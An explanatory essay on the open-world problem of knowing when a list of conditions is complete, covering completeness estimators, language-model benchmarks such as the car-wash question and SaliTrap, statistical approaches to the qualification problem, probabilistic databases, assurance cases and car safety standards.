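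Sometimes knowing how many items belong on a list is enough to show that it is complete. Let K be the set of winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics in a knowledge base, and Kⁱ the set of all actual winners. If every entry is correct, K is part of Kⁱ. If both sets also have 218 members, they must be identical, because a finite set cannot be the same size as a proper part of itself. A curator who has the right total can therefore confirm that nobody is missing without searching for more winners. The total is easy to find because the body that awards the prize knows every winner.

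Razniewski and colleagues also describe completeness statements with dates, such as "Nobel Prize winners are complete until 2023". How long such a statement stays reliable depends on where new items come from. A list of Einstein's own publications that was complete in 2018 was probably still complete in 2023, but a list of books about him may not have been, since anyone can write another.

### Estimating what is missing

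When nobody can supply the total, statisticians can sometimes estimate it. A biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the next day's catch has marks, then the seven fish were probably about 40% of the population, so the pond holds roughly 17. Razniewski and colleagues describe a related formula for lists that many people edit:

estimated total = D / (1 − f₁/n)

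The estimated total number of items is D/(1 − f₁/n), where D is the number of items on the list, n is the number of different items in a recent sample, and f₁ is the number that appeared in the sample exactly once. If a carmaker has listed 60 kinds of obstacle, and a month of driving included 40 of them, four only once, the estimate is 60/0.9, or about 67, so about seven kinds are missing. The formula does not identify them or show whether any are dangerous. If every kind in the sample had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be exactly 60, even if there were another kind that turns up once in ten million journeys.

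*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* takes another approach, which treats collecting traffic scenarios like drawing coloured balls from an urn. Engineers assume that a category with a chosen probability is missing, then calculate how much data they would need to be confident of having every category. If the missing category has probability p, the chance that n independent scenarios all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, about three million scenarios reduce this chance to 5%. The calculation is useful, but it applies only to categories at least as common as the assumed one.

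Both methods also require someone to recognise a new kind of thing when they see it. If analysts file a worker in reflective strips under "pedestrian", the count of kinds does not change. Razniewski and colleagues advise using such statistical estimates only as a last resort, because they are the least reliable option.

### Roads and recordings

When people can know that a list is complete, they have a way to produce or inspect every item that belongs on it. Starting at zero and repeatedly adding one produces every natural number, reading a directory reveals every file in it, and a record company issues every recording on its label. The general premise that Russell asked for is that the method leaves nothing out, and people can have good evidence for that, for example from studying how a directory works.

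No single person or organization produces all the conditions on a public road. Clothing companies introduce new materials, cities install new lights, and people walk into the road carrying whatever they like. No one can inspect all these conditions either. An engineer could examine every object on a street today, but that would not show what will be there tomorrow, or which properties of the objects matter to a car's automatic brake.

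The owner of a fenced site could come closer to a complete list of what may appear there by admitting only approved vehicles and clothing, much like emptying a directory and then controlling what goes into it. But the owner can't control fog or low sun, and in an unrestricted environment nobody controls what enters.

If a camera is the software's only source of information, the list of all possible images, which we know, covers everything the software could receive, but safety also depends on conditions the images don't show. An outside condition can change the software's response only by changing the images. Ice under snow, however, changes how far the car slides without changing the image.

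A carmaker with a million driving recordings can count the files, open each one and know that it has reached the end. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* separates two questions about completeness. The first is whether the driving data contains all the relevant details of the domain in which the car will operate. No exhaustive inspection could settle this for an open road. The second is whether the scenario descriptions capture all the relevant details in the data. Engineers can inspect every file, but they have to know what to look for. They can establish whether any recording shows a person in reflective strips, if the strips are visible and the people checking are careful, but they cannot establish in the same way that every other detail is irrelevant. If a later crash draws attention to a new detail, they can go back through all the files and find out whether it was there.

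## Whether learned systems need the list

If trained systems picked up the relevant conditions without anyone naming them, engineers would have less reason to search their recordings for missing details. One view is that they do, and that the frame problem and the qualification problem were problems with hand-written rules that lost their importance when programmers began to train systems on examples. The opposing view is that people still draw up a list when they choose the training data, variables and objective, but one that is harder to read.

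### Learning preconditions from experience

The best argument for learning is the example of people. Nobody gives a child a list of everything that can stop a boat. The child rides in boats, hears stories about them, and later looks for the oars without a reminder. This fits Dreyfus's view that people rely on skill more than on stored facts.

A machine could learn about boats in a similar way. Suppose a ferry robot makes a thousand crossings and records how low the boat sits in the water and whether it arrives. If boats that sit low sink more often, the robot can learn to stay ashore when the boat sits low, even without a rule or a word for leaks. The lesson also covers overloaded boats, which a rule about leaks would miss. Language models learn from text in which huge numbers of people describe what went wrong. Such a model can suggest a dead key as the reason a car won't start, a cause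 missing from Thielscher's list of four.

In *Common Sense Is All You Need*, Latapie (2025) claims that learning of this kind resolves the qualification problem. He says that AI systems can discover preconditions "through trial and error in their domains", and that probabilistic models let them act on partial knowledge. He thinks such learning also resolves the frame problem, because a system that acts in an environment gets feedback about what matters there. As evidence that this is possible, he says that all animals have enough common sense to find food and avoid danger. But he argues that existing AI systems lack the common sense of a cat, and that cars will not drive themselves everywhere without human help until engineers fix this.

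Animals can act well without a written list, but they still miss some obstacles, as when birds fly into windows. Trial and error teaches a learner only about the obstacles it meets, and the ferry robot's thousand crossings will probably miss the rare ones. An emergency brake can hardly be trained by letting it make errors with real pedestrians, so its makers use recordings, simulators and mannequins, and they have to decide which situations to include.

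Latapie would answer such worries by keeping systems within structured domains, where the rules are consistent and the possible scenarios are few enough to manage. That would help on a fenced site. However, he counts the physical world as a structured domain because physical laws hold there, and those laws do not limit what people may carry across a road.

### Where the list went

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that learning has only moved the list. He calls the finite set of conditions that an inference takes into account its frame. Programmers used to write the frame into rules. In machine learning, he says, it lies in the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the model's architecture and the way engineers connect the model to other systems. Fauriat discloses that Anthropic's language model Claude generated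 the article's prose under his direction, and says he stands by the final version. The article reviews other people's work and reports no experiment.

The emergency brake illustrates his point. If its makers record nobody wearing reflective strips, the data doesn't determine what effect the strips have. If the car has no sensor for wheel slip, training can't teach the software to detect ice hidden under snow. The training objective matters too. If one training picture in 10,000 shows a worker in strips, software that gets all of those pictures wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so training for average accuracy does little to correct those errors.

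Fauriat's main claim is that an omitted condition does not make a prediction more uncertain, because "it does not appear at all". He starts from a standard formula for the probability of an outcome Y:

Pr(Y) = Σₓ Pr(Y | X = x) Pr(X = x)

X stands for the conditions the analyst has chosen to track, and the sum runs over their possible values. The formula gives the right answer for any choice of X if its probabilities are right, but the analyst cannot use it to decide which conditions to track or to check whether the data behind the probabilities resembles the world.

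The claim is true of some omissions and false of others. Suppose a brake fails for 1% of pedestrians at night without strips and 90% of those with them, and its makers track only the light. If a tenth of the people in their night-time tests wear strips, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%, or 9.9%. The makers don't know that strips cause failures, but the higher rate gives them a reason to investigate. If nobody in the tests wears strips, they measure 1% and see nothing wrong. So an omitted condition is completely hidden only if it never varied in the data, or varied too rarely to affect the figures.

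Moving the list can also make it much longer. Fauriat writes that a system has no representation of things outside its training. This seriously limits a brake trained on a narrow set of recordings, but a general language model has learned from text about rowing boats, exhaust pipes and safety clothing, whether or not anyone regarded these as hazards when collecting the text. However, people can no longer inspect the list easily. A colleague can ask an analyst why one variable is in a model and another is not, but, as Fauriat says, nobody can readily see or dispute such choices in a neural network.

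Latapie and Fauriat disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both discuss the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning or search method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. Latapie replies that nobody needs a method for every possible problem, and that a method suited to one domain can do well there. Fauriat agrees, but points out that the choice of domain is then an assumption that the method cannot check. They also agree that a system can discover new conditions by exploring, though Fauriat adds that it isn't guaranteed to find them and that some experiments are too dangerous to try. Latapie explains how a learner could come to know more preconditions, which is compatible with Fauriat's claim that it could never know that it had them all.

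### Whether to walk to the car wash

A question that spread online in February 2026 tests how well learned systems use the preconditions they have picked up. Someone who wants to wash a car is 50 metres from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, from Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many language models, reports that 42 of the 53 gave the same wrong answer on a single run.

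The car's presence is a precondition much like the oars of McCarthy's boat, in that everyone knows it matters but hardly anyone would think to mention it. A model that answers wrongly may lack this knowledge or may have it and not use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested what would correct the answer by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with various instructions, 20 times for each, with the distance changed to 100 metres. One version added that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. Another told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, so that it had to state the task before recommending anything.

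A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, March 2026), tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and within more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching product.

| Model | Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | none | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | role and facts about the car | 6 of 20 |
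| Sonnet 4.5 | role and four steps | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | role, four steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | role and four steps | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | long product instructions with four steps, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | long product instructions with four steps, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it mostly had the knowledge but failed to use it. The four steps contain no information about cars, yet they helped far more than the facts did. After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the unaided model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The question was leading, but it could not have helped much if the model had lacked the relevant knowledge.

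Jo thinks the four steps work because the model writes down the requirement before it reaches a conclusion, and the rest of the answer then depends on that requirement. In all 17 correct answers, the line for the task was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This fits Jo's explanation, but it would also fit a model that was already heading for the right answer when it wrote that line.

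The follow-up shows that the improvement can be fragile. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before reasoning. In one informal test, the response opened by recommending walking, went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. However, the long instructions differed from the short ones in many ways, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the four steps rather than the newer model. Both studies cover one question and one family of models.

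### When the right answer proves little

A model may also answer "drive" without taking account of the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, note that a model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right every time. To catch this, they ask a second question where the precondition no longer applies, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes account of the precondition should change its answer.

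They wrote 100 such pairs, changing as little as possible between the two versions. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the difficulty of carrying it. Human raters checked that the change reversed the sensible choice. Ten models then answered each version seven times. Let p₁ be how often a model chooses the action that the precondition requires when the precondition applies, and p₂ how often it chooses the same action when the precondition does not apply. The score is the difference:

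S = p₁ − p₂

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always recommends driving scores 0. Some of the results were:

| | p₁ | p₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figure somewhat overstates people's performance, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a precondition that applied, but in 18% of its answers it observed one that did not. All ten models made this second kind of error more often than the first, so a test that checked only for missed preconditions would overrate them all.

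Li and colleagues also measured how seven models with publicly available weights responded to distance. They calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for 14 distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, so that a positive score favours walking. They did this for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations:

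s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for the coffee shop + δ

where δ was a roughly constant negative number for each model. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at short distances because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving.

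In Reiter's axioms, an action is impossible if a precondition fails, whatever else is true. In these seven models, the precondition that a car wash needs a car was one consideration among several, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. People who hope that models will learn preconditions from experience therefore need to show that the models also give them enough weight.

### A benchmark made of traps

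In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested a wider range of preconditions with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as stated. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers, about six on average, that invite a calculation of costs or times. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to produce a plan that ignores it.

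The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, eight models passed less than 30%, and all 12 failed the same 207 items. These figures do not estimate how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that had caused failures. They tested candidate requests on four strong models, all among the 12. If one of these models spotted the trap in a naturally worded request, the process rewrote the request to hide the trap better.

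The benchmark is more informative about why models fail. In 44% of its responses, GLM-5.1 pointed out the trap but went along with the request anyway. For four models, Wu and colleagues took responses of this kind and asked the model about the underlying fact without the surrounding story. For each model, more than 90% of the new responses passed. They conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models had. This is well supported for these cases, but the original responses had already mentioned the problem, so the models could be expected to state it again. The experiment did not include the many cases in which a model never objected.

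Wu and colleagues provide better evidence about those cases in a further test, where they instructed two models to check first whether a task was feasible. This substantially raised the models' scores on the full benchmark. The instruction included no facts about spoons or petrol, so the models must already have known what they needed for the additional passes. But SaliTrap has no matching feasible requests, and the same instruction might also lead a model to object to those. This is a concern because one of Li and colleagues' prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine percentage points on questions where a precondition applied, but made the model no better at telling when one did.

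### Choosing among ten facts

A model might do better if someone set out all the facts for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, June 2025) tested this with a prompt that listed ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in flower. The models had to decide which facts mattered for a walk to the library and suggest a route. They were then told that a path near the café had closed and that the user also wanted to take a train to a museum. The new request made the train delays relevant, a small example of Fodor's point that relevance depends on background facts.

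Thirteen models, counting two versions of one model separately, answered five times each. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60 for qualities such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6, followed by GPT-4o with 47.0, while several small models scored below 10. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear because GPT-4o did all the marking, including that of its own answers.

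Even a reliable version of this test would cover only part of the difficulty. Dennett's robots had to find the fact about the bomb among everything they knew, whereas Oka's models had to pick out the relevant facts from a list of ten that the prompt's writer had already compiled. Strong models can evidently do this, which earlier critics of AI might have expected to be harder. But the models did not have to check whether a relevant fact was missing from the list, such as that the library was closed.

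### What a perfect score would establish

Many of these scores are out of date. On another page, Opper shows Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all choosing to drive to the car wash, each in a single run and for the right reason. None of the studies here tested a model released since August 2026, so the scores may greatly understate what newer models can do.

Models may answer the car-wash question correctly partly because it is famous. According to Jo, one online discussion of it drew 943 comments, many presumably containing the answer. A later model could have learned that answer from its training data, or its makers could have trained it on similar questions. In that case, people noticed a missing condition and then supplied it in the next round of training, much as a carmaker might add recordings of reflective strips after reading about the crosswalk tests.

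Scores on such tests, good or bad, do not show whether a model's training was complete. A model that recommends walking and then corrects itself has evidently learned that the car must be there but failed to use that condition. Better instructions may be enough to fix this. A model that has never learned that slotted spoons leak needs more data. If nobody knows that a certain fabric interferes with a certain sensor, neither remedy helps until somebody tests the fabric. A language model might usefully suggest the test, but engineers would still have to run it.

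Benchmark writers have to know the right answers to mark the responses, so every item tests a condition that somebody already knows about, and a condition that nobody has discovered cannot lower a model's score. A model that passed all 1,145 SaliTrap items would have shown that it could handle those impossibilities as the benchmark words them.

A perfect score may not even carry over to the same question in another setting. Sonnet 4.6 answered the question correctly 100 times out of 100 with the short instructions. If those trials were independent, its failure rate in that setting is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. With the long product instructions and the first user profile, it failed on the same question 20 times out of 20.

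## Whether safe action needs a complete list

A ferry robot may be safe enough to use even if nobody can show that it has learned everything that can stop a boat. In Koopman's version of the open-world argument, the risk only has to be one that people will accept. Engineers can try to measure that risk by counting how often an action goes wrong, whatever the cause. They can also act on the list they have and change what they do when they learn of an omission.

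### Letting the success rate include the exceptions

In *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (1992), Tenenberg and Weber proposed that an agent should record how often an action succeeds instead of trying to list everything that can stop it. Suppose a car has started 95% of the times someone turned the key. Dead batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and causes nobody has thought of account for the other 5%. A driver can therefore expect the car to start, with a 95% degree of belief, without knowing the causes of failure.

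The agent can also keep rates for narrower sets of cases, which statisticians call reference classes. In one of Tenenberg and Weber's examples, the car starts 70% of the time in cold weather, but 90% of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. The agent normally uses the narrowest class that fits what it knows, so a driver who notices frost lowers the estimate to 70%, then raises it to 90% on remembering the antifreeze. This method is nonmonotonic, like default reasoning, and it handles exceptions to exceptions easily because each case has its own rate. For example, a potato in the exhaust pipe usually stops the engine, but a car with two exhaust pipes usually starts anyway.

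Using rates also avoids a mistake that default rules encourage. If a driver assumes by default each morning that the car will start, applying that default to all future mornings implies that the car will always start and that nobody ever needs to replace a battery. Tenenberg and Weber compare this to a lottery, where it is reasonable to assume that any given ticket will lose but absurd to conclude that no ticket will win. With a 95% success rate and independent attempts, the chance that every start succeeds is about 90% for two starts, 86% for three and 8% for fifty.

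The same method applies to the frame problem. If an illegally parked car has a 90% chance of escaping the tow truck in any given hour, it has an 81% chance of still being there after two hours and a 73% chance after three. A program can similarly estimate the probability that a gun loaded years ago is still loaded, without having to conclude that it is or isn't.

An overall rate includes each exception in proportion to how often it occurs. Reflective strips, for example, raised the brake's measured failure rate to 9.9%. Tenenberg and Weber conclude that this rate reflects every exception, including those unknown to the agent. But a rate that is correct for one mix of cases can be badly wrong for another. If a brake fails for 0.1% of ordinary pedestrians and 90% of those in strips, its overall failure rate is about 0.11% where one pedestrian in 10,000 wears strips, but about 45% at night-time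 roadworks where half do.

### Three hundred crossings

Suppose that a boat has crossed a river 300 times without a failure. If each crossing has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. We can find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The record shows with 95% confidence that the boat's failure rate is below about 1%, because a boat with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. The calculation does not use any information about leaks, oars or hawks, and it would be the same if a million different things could stop the boat.

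However, a 1% limit is not very reassuring. A boat with that failure rate has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 300 crossings. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the operator would need about three million crossings without a failure.

The result also assumes that future crossings will resemble past ones. If all 300 took place in summer, the operator learns very little from them about ice. This is the Bosch researchers' representativeness challenge again. But the assumption is weaker than completeness. The operator does not have to know what sinks boats, as long as those things are no more common in future than they were during the 300 crossings. Keeping to the same route, season and load makes this more likely.

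Tenenberg and Weber's rule for choosing a rate can be dangerous when a condition is new. The agent uses the general figure when the figure for a narrower class is vaguer. This is sensible for predicting whether an unfamiliar kind of bird can fly. But suppose ice appears on the river for the first time. No crossings in ice are on record, so the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the agent would rely on the 300 summer crossings. If the boat carries passengers, having no figure for ice is a good reason to stay ashore until somebody has tested the boat in ice.

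### Doubts about probabilities

McCarthy and Hayes had already considered probabilities in their 1969 paper on the frame problem. They agreed that a program would eventually need to represent the probabilities of events, but objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They were unsure how to do this for sentences with words like "every" and "some" in a way that matched how strongly people actually believe them. They also thought that people ordinarily lack the information to assign numbers, so a formalism that required numbers could not express what people know.

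Tenenberg and Weber largely avoid the objection about missing information by using intervals. An agent that knows nothing about a rate can record that it lies between 0 and 1, which is true but useless for making a decision. The objection about "every" matters more for the open-world argument, because the claim that a list is complete is a claim about every relevant factor. Neither 300 successful crossings nor a million recordings can establish the probability that only rain, darkness and cyclists are relevant to the brake. The statistical method does not require this probability, because it estimates the chance that the next attempt will fail, which can be low even if the list is certainly incomplete.

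Burton and Herd cite the economist Sheila Dow's requirement that, to measure a probability, people must know both the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. The boat meets the first condition because it either arrives or does not, even if nobody can list every cause of failure. The second condition is harder to meet because the structure may change when the river freezes. Burton and Herd place unknown unknowns at a level of uncertainty where engineers can no longer get reliable numbers and have to depend largely on qualitative judgement.

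Dennett had raised a different difficulty, that an agent with all the right statistics still has to find the ones it needs in time. Tenenberg and Weber reply that any solution must trade accuracy against effort. Weber was working on a method that considers preconditions in order of their statistical effect, so that an agent short of time can stop early with a rough estimate. A rare condition that makes failure almost certain may have little effect on the average, but it would greatly change the estimate once the agent knew it was present.

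### A ceiling for unrecorded facts

An overall success rate doesn't help much when people need to reason about a particular unrecorded fact. A probabilistic database gives each recorded fact a probability and, following the closed-world assumption, gives every other fact a probability of 0. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, argue that assuming 0 is wrong for knowledge bases that programs build from the web. These programs find many facts but keep only the most probable. In NELL, one such knowledge base, 99% of the entries have a probability above 0.91.

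The programs cannot keep every fact, because storing a probability for every possible pair of siblings among seven billion people would take 196 exabytes. But treating the discarded facts as impossible makes it hard to learn. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence, a fact whose probability starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. An engineer who gave every unlisted hazard a probability of 0 would have the same problem.

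Ceylan and colleagues instead allow each unrecorded fact t a range of probabilities:

0 ≤ P(t) ≤ λ

A fact enters the database only if its probability reaches the threshold λ, so the probability of an unrecorded fact lies between 0 and λ. The answer to a question is therefore also a range. If the question contains no negation, treating all unrecorded facts as false gives the lowest answer, and assigning each of them probability λ gives the highest.

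For example, suppose that λ is 0.1 and that a database of river hazards does not record ice, a floating log or a loose cable at today's crossing point. If each hazard has probability 0, as the closed-world assumption holds, the chance that at least one is there is also 0. If each has probability 0.1 and they are independent, the chance that none is there is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the chance of at least one is 0.271. The chance therefore lies between 0 and 0.271, and a cautious boatman would plan for the higher figure.

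The method assumes that the facts are independent. If no two of the hazards could occur together, the chance of meeting one could be as high as 0.3. The range also widens quickly as the number of unrecorded facts grows, and with thirty it runs from 0 to about 0.96, which is almost useless to the boatman. Ceylan and colleagues suggest narrowing such ranges with further constraints, such as a limit on the average probability of unrecorded facts, but that limit has to be justified.

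The ceiling also needs a justification. A program that reads the web may have assigned a fact a probability below λ and discarded it for that reason. Nobody has estimated the chance that reflective strips would disturb the brake, so a carmaker who applied the same 10% ceiling to them would be guessing.

Ceylan and colleagues also assume a fixed, finite set of individuals, which is a form of domain closure. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) removes this limit by allowing infinitely many unrecorded facts, with probabilities that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. In one example, an unrecorded fact about the number i has probability 2⁻ⁱ, so a fact about 3 has probability 1/8 and a fact about 10 has probability 1/1,024. These facts can involve infinitely many new individuals, but they can only use predicates that the database already has, so a hazard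 that those predicates can't describe gets no probability.

### Recording reasons for doubt

Engineers can act on a conclusion without estimating the effect of omissions, and withdraw it if they find an omission that undermines it. They often set out such conclusions in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim such as "this brake is safe". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) says that the people who write these arguments should also record defeaters, which are reasons for doubting the argument. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak to support a claim, and others are evidence that the claim is false. The writers have to answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. They must also examine any remaining doubt and make a conscious decision about it.

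In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, which is much like the 300 crossings, an analyst argues that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, as a boat that sank 40 times might have made 300 successful crossings. The analyst therefore changes the claim to N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures. Reviewers may then ask whether the testers could tell a correct result from a wrong one, whether they followed a sound procedure, and whether they tested the software that will go into service.

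Even if the analyst answers all three questions, it follows that the testing was sound only if nothing else could have gone wrong with it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the premises of a finished argument to entail its conclusion, so they require the argument to include this condition as a premise, a closure axiom for doubts, with its own evidence. If the argument's writers cannot support that premise, they can enter a placeholder such as "something missing here", which at least keeps the gap visible.

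Such a placeholder can drastically reduce confidence in the whole argument. If the premises are independent and together entail the conclusion, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each premise. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, early in a project, a team might assign 95% to claims it expects to support well and 1% to a placeholder. Ten claims at 95% give about 60% confidence in the conclusion, and adding one placeholder reduces this to 0.6%. The numbers are deliberately exaggerated to show the team where to work next. But a team without evidence for completeness cannot raise the 1% by improving the other ten claims.

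Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how well the evidence distinguishes a claim c from its negation. One measure they describe is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of getting the evidence e if the claim c is true. Suppose a boat's failure rate is either 0.1% or 2%, and the claim is that it is 0.1%. The probability of 300 crossings without failure is about 74% if the claim is true and 0.2% if it is false. The measure is then about 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. Now suppose the claim is that a brake works for people wearing reflective strips, and the evidence is a million recordings in which nobody wears them. If the recordings are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the measure is 0.

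In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) accepts that full knowledge of a system's safety would require omniscience, and asks instead for a well-justified belief. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the people making the argument must have dealt with every doubt that anyone has identified, and that no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. A careful company could meet this standard. But they also write that an argument fails the criterion "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". There may always be such doubts about a public road, so no argument that a self-driving car is safe could meet this stricter version.

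Counting defeaters does not solve the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to score an argument as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x the number resolved. A team that has identified ten and resolved nine scores 9|10. If it had never thought of the unresolved one, it would have scored 9|9, which looks better. A team could also improve its score by adding trivial doubts that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that writers give their reasons for including or dismissing each one.

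A better safeguard is to have other people look for the omissions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which would need only one strong defeater. The team may well find conditions that the designers overlooked, but it cannot show that none remain. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is also far from standard practice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

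### Checking an argument by program

Programs can do part of the reviewers' work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that translates an assurance case into logical rules and tries to prove its main claim. The case's writers first label each statement with the objects it is about, the properties it gives them and the environment in which it applies. If the tool finds a proof, it displays it. Otherwise, it tries to prove the claim's negation, which can show the user an unresolved defeater or missing support.

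The tool relies partly on negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved. Murugesan and colleagues tried the tool on an argument about ArduCopter, an open-source drone, with a rule that every assessment of the drone must be complete. The argument did not include a statement that the security assessment was complete, so the tool reported a problem. Negation as failure is cautious here because it makes people check whether someone finished the assessment. It is less cautious when it treats a defeater as absent because nobody has recorded one, since the argument's writers may not have looked for any.

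Murugesan and colleagues call the check on the drone's assessments a completeness check, but it covers only objects and properties that the writers have defined in advance. In another of their examples, a father must decide whether to let a student, Tim, drive his son to a football game. The argument includes evidence about Tim's driving but nothing about the condition of Tim's car. A tool of this kind compares the argument with what has been defined, so it could detect the omission only if someone had already listed the car and required a claim about its condition.

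### What the car standards ask for

The car safety standard ISO 21448 uses both statistics and a search for omissions. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but a system's design or performance is inadequate for some situation, and it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A condition that exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition, and reflective strips would be an example. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from non-hazardous ones. Developers have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not have to prove that they have found them all.

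According to Burton, the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with validation targets, which are test results that developers can use to argue that they have met it. Burton's formula for safe behaviour, in which a guarantee G holds for every input that satisfies the assumptions A, then becomes a weaker requirement:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

A brake can meet an acceptance criterion of, for example, 99.9999% even if it fails under conditions nobody has listed, provided those conditions are rare enough. The open-world argument therefore does not show that the criterion is impossible to meet.

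It is still difficult to show that a car meets it. The probability depends on how often each input occurs on the road, and Burton writes that nobody can perfectly characterize this for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Developers who only count failures in their tests in effect treat every test input as equally likely. For the brake discussed above, they would measure a failure rate of about 45% if half the mannequins wore strips, and 0.1% if none did. Burton therefore wants developers to combine failure rates with targeted tests of a model's weaknesses and evidence about how well the rest of the car compensates for the model's errors.

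Engineers do not agree on how to apply the standard to machine learning. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety researchers and engineers, calls it "notoriously ambiguous" for this purpose. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends safety requirements to datasets. Developers can check a dataset against these requirements, but the check cannot detect a problem that no requirement covers.

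In the seminar report, Troubitsyna and colleagues expect the work to continue after a system goes into use, and they want developers to update their safety arguments with evidence from the field. The National Academies also expect the work to continue, and describe an "outer loop" in which developers detect something new, collect data about it and retrain the system. They recommend caution in the meantime. A car should slow down if it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, and should leave the object plenty of room if it is new and looks capable of moving.

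Slowing down for unidentified objects is a good rule because it covers any number of objects that nobody has listed. But it works only if the car can detect when its classification is uncertain. The ten-class classifier that labelled a deer a cyclist did so with the same confidence it had assigned to a real cyclist, so the rule would not have made the car slow down.

Correcting a mistake afterwards also doesn't help the people it has already harmed. A ferry robot that meets thin ice near the bank can turn back and add ice to its list, but a carmaker may learn about reflective strips only when one of its cars hits a road worker.
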